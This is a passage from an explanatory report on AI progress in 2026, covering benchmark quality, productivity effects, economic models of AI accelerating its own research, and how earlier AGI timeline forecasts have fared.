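Programmers can judge AI-written code by whether a project's maintainers would add it to their software. In METR's March 2026 study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. If a model passes the tests on 80% of the tasks and maintainers accept half of those changes, they would accept its work on only 40% of the tasks. METR warns that people who take benchmark scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are when they work without human feedback.

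The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around this problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they write good code. Each task is a real issue from an open-source project. The grading combines hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The checklist covers whether the change works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's style and conventions.

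### Jobs and productivity

Changes in employment are much harder to attribute to AI than proofs or security reports. In the fall of 2026, Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 workers, according to thezvi, who listed the news under the heading "They Took Our Jobs". But a company may cut staff because AI does part of the work, because it needs the money for data centers, or because it hired too many people earlier.

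Comparing hiring for jobs that AI can largely do with hiring for similar jobs that it can't, at the same companies, would be better evidence than one company's announcement.

AI's effect is even harder to isolate in national productivity statistics, which divide output by hours worked. If AI saves 5% of the time on 30% of all work, productivity rises by 1.5%, or half a percentage point a year over three years. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

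It is also becoming hard to find people who don't use AI to compare with those who do, as METR (2026) found in its second trial with programmers. AI's effect on a whole profession is hard to isolate once almost everyone in it uses AI.

### Why effects lag behind ability

Computers have made some kinds of checking very fast. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that on October 16 OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and that a Lean version of the proof was ready a day later. People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean matches the paper's claim.

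Understanding a proof takes longer. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the unique games conjecture since about 2009, spent most of October studying OpenAI's proof with several other experts and GPT-6 Astra before giving talks on it. Her first impression, quoted in Aaronson's *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, was that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. The proof was one of 372 results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant.

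Much of the new mathematics may also have no direct use. Huiberts reports that the smallest shape in the Hirsch counterexample has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that real simplex programs use tricks the conjecture ignores. Fortnow expects the algorithm behind the October 16 result will never beat the programs people already use for such problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). OpenAI's new method for the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, cuts the number of steps from about n × log n to n × √(log n). For a million data points, that is at most a 4.5-fold saving, and extra overhead could cancel it out. Aaronson still expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas behind the proofs.

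Outside mathematics, researchers usually have to check results with experiments, which the law often requires. Suppose a medicine takes two years to design and eight to test and get approved. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 8.2, so the whole process is about 1.2 times as fast. Even instant design would leave eight years of testing and approval. AI could shorten trials by picking better candidates or finding suitable patients sooner, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years will still take at least that long.

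Adoption takes time, even when the danger of waiting is obvious. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that in early December the US government and eight large companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography after recent advances in code-breaking. An AI system can find a weakness in days or weeks, but the owners of every affected bank, phone and server then have to replace the vulnerable encryption.

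## Models of AI speeding up its own development

A constant doubling time implies that progress continues at the same percentage rate however good AI becomes at research. But AI already does part of the work of improving AI, and may have made frontier progress about 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. If its contribution keeps growing, doubling times could keep getting shorter. Economists and forecasters have built several models of this feedback with similar equations, but their predicted dates differ by years because the most important inputs are hard to measure.

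### When each doubling is faster than the last

The standard equation comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

where θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes the returns to adding effort. If it is 1, twice as much effort produces discoveries twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort duplicates other work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If β is zero, each 1% improvement takes as much effort as the last, and if it is positive, each takes more.

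Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ × A^(−β) × R^λ. With constant effort and a positive β, growth slows down. Now suppose AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as much AI labor, so R might rise in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get faster if λ is greater than β and slower if it is smaller. The table starts from a six-month doubling.

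| λ − β | Each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87× | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 1× | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15× | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would take 46 months, so the equation makes A infinite by then. Real progress would reach some physical limit first, or the exponents would change. In the last row, A grows about 95-fold in five years, compared with about 1,000-fold if the doubling time stayed at six months.

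### What is known about λ and β

Researchers can't observe either exponent directly, but they can estimate the ratio. If research effort grows at a steady rate, growth in A settles at the point where the extra effort just makes up for the rising difficulty. At that point,

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

with both rates measured in logarithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Wu and eight other economists, assumes that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. That gives a ratio of exactly 1, on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

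Small changes in the data can move the ratio above or below 1. The paper cites one estimate that the efficiency of frontier pretraining improves 2.5× a year, which would give a ratio of 0.83. Another estimate, that the efficiency of the whole training process improves 10× a year, would give 2.1. Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff at the leading companies grew 2× to 3× a year, but OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

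There is some historical reason for caution. Wu and co-authors note that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research. Earlier studies of software and AI algorithms also found that better algorithms alone don't make further ones easy enough to find for growth to speed up. For growth to speed up, AI also has to add research effort.

### Why experiments may hold research back

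More AI researchers don't automatically produce more research, because they also need chips to test their ideas. To see how much this matters, suppose that labor L and experimental compute E both start at 1 and combine as

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas model. When ρ is negative, a shortage of compute limits research no matter how much labor is available.

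| ρ | Research effort with 10× the labor | Research effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2× | unlimited |
| −0.15 | 2.9× | about 100× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 2× |

The first two rows would be almost impossible to tell apart from today's data, although they imply very different futures.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily research labor and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the training runs they are meant to improve. If they do, a fixed set of chips can run fewer useful experiments each year.

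In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa guesses that λ is between 0.8 and 1 if labor and compute grow together, and that β is between 0.3 and 1. λ − β could therefore range from −0.2 to 0.7. But Kwa credits labor with only 12% to 35% of λ, so extra labor alone has an exponent of at most 0.35. With compute fixed, progress would slow for nearly every combination of these values.

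The compute bottleneck could be weaker than it appears. Companies have favored methods that work at large scale because they had more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods they could test with little compute, and AI could help them choose better experiments. A company could measure the bottleneck by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

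### How strong the feedback is now

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced the economists' paper in a July 2026 note for METR. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from slight assistance to fully autonomous research. The paper instead examines self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed.

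The test uses the ECI, where a one-point rise corresponds to a rise of about 0.15 in the natural logarithm of training compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, and λ equals β, acceleration sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%.

Wu and co-authors estimate the actual figure from two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated a 4× speed-up. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because the staff probably overestimated the speed-up.

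This result is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year instead of 3×, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If the speed-up was only 2×, the estimate falls to 4%, below both thresholds. The estimate is also an average since early 2025, so it would obscure any recent increase. Taken literally, the doubling in Anthropic's staff polls between Mythos 5 and the best internal model would pass the 15% threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 ECI points apart.

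Progress can also accelerate for a while and then slow down. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one 10 times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and even reducing its compute to zero would only halve the total. Some processes are already near their limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

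The test holds people and compute fixed, but companies keep adding both. More capable models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next models. As long as customers and investors keep paying, acceleration can continue even when the feedback through algorithms is too weak to sustain it alone. Whitfill and Cunningham call their numbers a very loose first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

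### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, includes this feedback in a much larger model, with 33 parameters. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes milestones that lead from automated coding to superintelligence.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and the extra labor speeds up research. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would lay off its human software engineers to keep using.

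Next, AI develops research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Better taste produces more progress from the same chips, so it can ease the compute bottleneck. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

In the last stage, AI's taste keeps improving beyond the human range. AI first matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work, then becomes much better than the best humans. How long this takes depends mostly on a parameter for how quickly taste improves as models become more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, sets it at 3, while Eli Lifland sets it at 2.3. AI Futures Project identifies this parameter as the biggest source of disagreement about the later stages.

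The August 2026 version also accounts for the time it takes to train a new model with better methods. This makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The first version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons to the level at which coding would be fully automated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers work with AI) as alternatives to time horizons.

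The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2×, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at 5 months, and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20×. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. With the 4× uplift from Anthropic's survey and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date is May 2027.

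In the full model, each doubling takes less time as automation nears completion. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's update, the uplift method gave Kokotajlo a median date of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

The revenue method relies on the observation that the leading developer's revenue has grown 10-fold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The forecasters must then guess what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

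### How the dates have moved

The model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland's own median estimate was 2030. The December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model, largely because it assumed AI would help less before that point.

The forecast dates have moved earlier ever since. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of new models and METR's revised tasks, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one.

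In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that by November they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The change is especially large for Lifland, who a year earlier had not expected even the Automated Coder until 2032.

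The forecasters made the November revision in response to METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, from which they calculated a 1.7× speedup in AI progress. They judged this to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But the 1.7× figure applies only to Anthropic, and the 1.3× estimated for the frontier as a whole would justify a smaller revision.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

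Kwa built a simpler model in about 15 hours, partly because the larger one is so sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. It uses the same feedback equation, with S for software efficiency, L for human labor and C for compute:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here α and ζ are the returns to labor and compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labor. This factor is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. As effective compute C × S grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve toward 100% but never reaches it.

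| Feature | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Full automation of coding | possible | never quite complete |
| Research taste | a separate skill | no separate treatment |
| Labor and compute | ρ of about −0.15 | Cobb-Douglas |
| Role of time horizons | one of three methods | none |

In Kwa's simulations, the median year for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029, which is roughly how fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing now, and more slowly after that.

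A hand calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. With values in the middle of these ranges, 99% automation requires about 2 million times the effective compute of January 2026. Effective compute would grow that much by autumn 2031 if it rose 13× a year, with 2.6× coming from compute and 5× from software. The date would be early 2029 if the 4.5 figure were right and mid-2034 if the 67 figure were. It therefore depends heavily on how capability translates into automation, even before counting any feedback from AI speeding up its own development.

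METR lists no revised version of the model among its notes up to mid-November 2026. Kwa's July note on Anthropic estimated that coding agents more than double researchers' output. That is close to the February model's result, a speed-up of 1.9× by July with the same middle values.

### Little data and long extrapolations

Both models depend on parameters that their builders mostly guessed. The doubling time for uplift, for example, is based largely on two surveys at Anthropic. One gave a median of 1.25× among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the other a geometric mean of 4×. The surveys covered different people and used different averages, so the apparent growth could be badly wrong. Kwa describes the smaller model's parameters as educated guesses and doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

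The forecasters reply that different methods give similar answers. AI Futures Project found that time horizons, uplift and revenue all implied similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Kwa's dates also change fairly little under different assumptions. Raising β to 0.9 delays 99% automation only to 2034, and the date moves past 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow.

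This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. Lifland also looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing some of them. Kwa's model is a simplified version of theirs, so the two could share the same mistakes.

Forecasts based on time horizons also have to extrapolate far beyond the data. The best 80% horizon on METR's chart is about 4 hours, while Kokotajlo requires a year, or about 2,000 working hours, which is nine doublings more. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a year in the spring of 2029, so the April forecast of mid-2028 assumed that later doublings would be faster. Kwa found that changing the parameter for this speed-up could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

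It is also unclear which tasks a one-year horizon should cover. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas would be years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight partly for these reasons, although uplift is harder to measure.

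### Tasks that resist automation

If AI could do 95% of coding instantly and none of the rest, programmers would work 20 times as fast. That 20-fold speed-up is Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder, but a company in this position would still need its engineers. A reader of the August update similarly objected that speeding up human programmers, by any amount, doesn't show that AI can work without them. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so the speed-up is a reasonable measure of how much is left. That is true only if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones. The AI Futures Model includes this assumption, because its automation curve would rise to 105% if it weren't capped at full automation.

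Kwa's model does not make this assumption and still predicts enormous gains, because 99% automation lets the same amount of human labor accomplish 100 times as much. An objection to this prediction therefore has to be that automation will stall well below 99%, for example at 80%, where the same labor would accomplish only five times as much.

That is most likely to happen in research judgment. According to Wu and co-authors, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in an April 2026 test of research decisions, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But those results cover tasks with verifiable answers, and in METR's November tests, models still did worse when people had to judge the work.

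AI could therefore get much better at research with clear measures of success while improving slowly elsewhere. The economists think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still broaden, because a system that searches only for higher benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any work.

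## Forecasts and how earlier ones have fared

Most published dates for human-level AI are based on people's judgment rather than explicit equations. As of late 2026, those dates range from 2027 to after 2050. Many of the same people have also made shorter-term forecasts that can now be checked for common errors.

### What a panel of experts expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

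In one question, panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. To qualify here, a system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

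The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date often quoted as the experts' forecast for AGI leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts were also predicting what panelists will say, and a panel may take years to agree that something has happened. A similarly framed question led to an error in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which the institute later corrected.

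The experts' answers about METR's tests are hard to reconcile with one another. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, or one doubling about every seven months, but did not expect 8 hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would have to take more than three years. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028 and the public in 2037. Some panelists may have doubted that METR could measure such long horizons, but otherwise the answers imply an abrupt slowdown. On May 8, before the survey had even closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam's figure for the same model is about 4 hours.)

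### Different tests for AGI

The best evidence that forecasts depend on the question asked comes from one panel of experts who answered several questions. They expected AI to handle 8-hour software tasks 20 years before AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that in late 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

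Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a much lower bar than the panel's. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI*, Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. An AI could meet that definition and still do worse than a good lawyer or engineer. It would fail the panel's test even if it beat excellent professionals in 95 out of 100 occupations.

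In December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that forecast, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On November 25 he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The two forecasts may cover different periods, since "by 2028" could include all of that year, while "before 2028" excludes it.

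| Forecaster | What has to happen | Asked in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | AI does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Anthropic staff | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | August 2026 | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | August 2026 | 39% expect it by 2030 |
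| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions can't explain the whole spread, though. Legg expects full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to come three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033, still well before the panel's date.

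Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also has a demanding definition. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Few 90th-percentile professionals would pass that test, yet his date is about 20 years earlier than the panel's, so he and the panel must disagree about how fast AI will progress.

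Hassabis's date has also moved quickly. At Davos in January 2026, he said AGI was 5 to 10 years away, and in May he said 2030, plus or minus a year, according to Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. By October he expected it in two to three years, so the middle of his range had moved about four years earlier in nine months. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes the shorter estimate partly to progress with AI agents. Marcus agrees with the definition Hassabis used in January, under which AI also needs physical skills, and expects no AGI this decade.

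### Anthropic's staff and the public

In October 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of its employees' expectations with the public's. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff between August 9 and 12, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. When Morning Consult surveyed 7,613 adults in September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

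About a quarter of Anthropic employees and a quarter of the public think AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten employees expect it to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Employees' early access to better models is probably not the main reason for this gap, because the groups should then also differ about what AI can do now.

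The kind of job doesn't explain much of the difference either. Anthropic employees expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expect 28%. The figure is 33% among Americans in computing, engineering and science, and 40% among those of them who use AI regularly. People who choose to work at Anthropic probably expected fast progress before they joined, and TecnoAndroid points out that the company's value depends on such expectations.

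The survey's economic answers are more extreme. From them, researchers inferred median expectations for US economic growth in 2030 of 17.1% among employees and 5.4% among the public, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double every 4.4 years, compared with 32 years at last year's 2.2%. Even the public's figure is more than twice last year's growth, which suggests either that ordinary Americans expect a lot from AI or that surveys measure beliefs about growth poorly. Most employees also expect unemployment above 12% in 2030, up from 4.2% now.

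### Scoring forecasts of tests and mathematics

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from a tournament the institute held in 2022. Participants underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, three leading tests of the time, and superforecasters did so the most. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, found that forecasters in a prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated benchmark scores. However, they overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

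The record for 2025 is better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that most median forecasts were fairly close to the results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds much larger errors in forecasts that ran to the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd is one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists, and his own forecasts from August 2025 were higher than most.

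| Test and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software), end of 2025 | 88%, survey median | 81% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40%, survey median | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60%, survey median | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62%, survey median | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd | 94% by September |
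| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23%, Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |

On FrontierMath, the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. Whether forecasters underestimated progress on that test therefore depends on the forecaster.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also misread percentages. When ability improves steadily, a score follows an S-shaped curve, and a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, FrontierMath's rise from 40% to 94% in nine months was slightly smaller than its rise from 2% to 40% during 2025. Extrapolating the 2025 pace on that scale would have produced a forecast close to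 the actual result.

Almost everyone expected AI to progress much more slowly in research mathematics than it did. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem such as a Millennium problem, according to Todd. He himself gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI's system settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

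The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, which looks better because the event happened before then. But spread evenly over 15 years, 60% is about 6% a year, and the first solution came within about a year. Todd had made a similar mistake. He expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, and the gap turned out to be small.

Experts haven't always underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing high school essays to folding laundry. Several years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions about right overall.

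### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are useful to examine because she published medians and ranges, then explained her errors. In December 2024, she overestimated how much AI would progress by the end of 2025 on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. But she underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

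Some of the revenue error may have come from the survey's starting figure, which was about $4.5 billion when the true one may have been $6.4 billion. The same growth from the higher figure would have raised her forecast to about $24 billion.

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than roughly 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had completed 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised her forecast to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

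She acknowledged the 12-hour estimate was noisy, and Barry's later analysis suggests it was too high. But the direction of her revision was right, since Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours by May. Nobody can properly score either forecast, because METR's older tasks can't measure longer horizons. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score implies a horizon of 55 to 80 hours, which is between the two forecasts.

Her other forecasts have held up well. She expected a top ECI score of 169 at the end of 2026, and the recent trend reaches 168.8 in early December. That forecast was hard to reconcile with her forecast of a 24-hour horizon. A score of 169 meant a 15-point rise, which by the usual rule is three doublings, and three doublings would raise her starting horizon of 5 hours to about 40 hours. She also forecast annualized revenue of $110 billion (range $60 billion to $300 billion) for the same three companies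 in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at $108 billion in the third quarter.

Cotra listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four. One was writing from scratch a paper good enough for a leading venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The autumn's results show that this prediction was wrong. The other four include organizing a wedding for 100 guests and making a festival-quality short film, and success at those is harder to check than a proof.

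### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts AI fully automating coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. Because its predictions have dates, its authors could compare the predicted pace with the actual one. For example, the scenario had a company's value rising from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise that much, so progress on this measure was roughly one-third as fast as predicted.

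*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace of progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected them to come later because they thought growth in compute and staff would slow.

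The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category, while a simple average of all predictions gives 75% even for 2025. One of the most important predictions has two grades because the forecast's published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. He still considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

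Naam grades the scenario far lower. It predicted that AI would by now be doing software tasks that take people months, more than 100 times as long as the tasks agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. But the scenario also warned of a gap between benchmark times and real work, so this comparison counts less against its forecast of benchmark results.

Other specialists underestimated how much AI would speed up research. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, according to thezvi. If AI is speeding up progress across the frontier as a whole by about 1.3×, however, that is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

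### Revenue and jobs

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated revenue, so it would be wrong to conclude that they simply underestimate test results and overestimate effects on the world. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July, according to Todd. Most panelists also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

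Employers, by contrast, overestimated AI's effect on jobs. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 39% now expect reductions in the coming year. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

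The difference is probably that a company has to change more to cut staff than to buy AI. It can buy access to a model the day it comes out, and the purchase counts as revenue even if the company is only experimenting. Before cutting staff, it has to consider whole jobs, including the parts that AI does badly. Revenue should therefore follow test scores fairly closely, while employment should follow much later and less predictably.

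### The dates companies set themselves

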